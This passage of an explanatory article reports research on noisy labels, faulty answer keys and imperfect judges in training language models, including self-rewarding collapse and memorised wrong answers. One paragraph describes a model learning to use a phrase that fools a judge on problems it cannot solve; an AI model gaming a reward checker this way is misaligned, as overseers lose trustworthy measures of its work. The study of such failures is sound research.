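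Luo and colleagues also prove that identifying every flipped label from one judgement per pair requires the two responses to differ in quality by a margin of order log n, where n is the number of pairs. Roughly, the logarithm arises because, in the usual model of preferences, an annotator picks the worse response through ordinary disagreement with a probability of about e^(−margin). Among 30,000 pairs, such choices become rare enough to ignore only when the margin exceeds ln 30,000, or about 10. Most pairs are probably much closer in quality, so some flipped labels will look like ordinary disagreement.

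### When the model produces its own examples

The theorems for independent draws assume that examples all come from the same distribution. A collection of worked solutions or recorded preferences roughly satisfies this assumption. In reinforcement learning, the checker judges the model's own solutions, which change as the model learns. The exception rate can therefore rise during training even if nobody changes the checker.

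Suppose a judge accepts 60% of wrong answers that contain a certain phrase and 2% of other wrong answers. If 1% of wrong answers contain the phrase at first, the false-positive rate is 2.6%. On problems the model cannot solve, using the phrase is the main way to earn a reward, so training makes it more common. Once half of the wrong answers contain it, the false-positive rate is 31%, and an estimate from the start of training would be far too low.

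Rahman and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used a model as its own teacher, rewarding each answer that agreed with the majority of its attempts. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first, but its performance collapsed after about 500 training steps. It had begun to give the same answer every time, so its attempts always agreed, whether or not the answer was right.

Zhu and Kang found that wrong reference answers can also reinforce a model's existing mistakes. The model had produced these wrong answers itself, so it could easily produce them again, and its average reward was 149% higher than with correct reference answers. Its solutions also became less varied, which made it less likely to find better ones.

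### Memorised exceptions

The teacher who is wrong 5% of the time would get about 100 answers wrong in a key of 2,048. A language model could easily memorise them, and an error bound based on the richness of all the rules the model could represent would guarantee almost nothing with a sample this small.

Rahman and colleagues found that Llama's training reward on mathematics rose almost equally fast whether the answer key was correct or mostly wrong, so the model was fitting wrong answers about as easily as right ones. The Qwen models received less reward during training when more of the key was wrong, and the errors harmed their performance on mathematics and science less than Llama's.

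Memorising the answer to one problem does not necessarily make a model worse at others, but the model can memorise answers instead of learning a method. When trained on eight problems with a correct answer key, Llama came close to its maximum reward after 55 steps, compared with 302 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Once a model earns nearly every reward, it learns little from further training. Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's, but they supported its correct answers less often, according to a language-model judge.

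To test whether earlier training could change this, Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with verified answers. The model now improved even with 70% of the key wrong. With the worked solutions alone, it did not improve meaningfully at that rate, and with the mathematical text and final solutions but no reasoning, it improved modestly. The error rate was 70% in every case, so the exception rate alone could not have predicted which models would learn.
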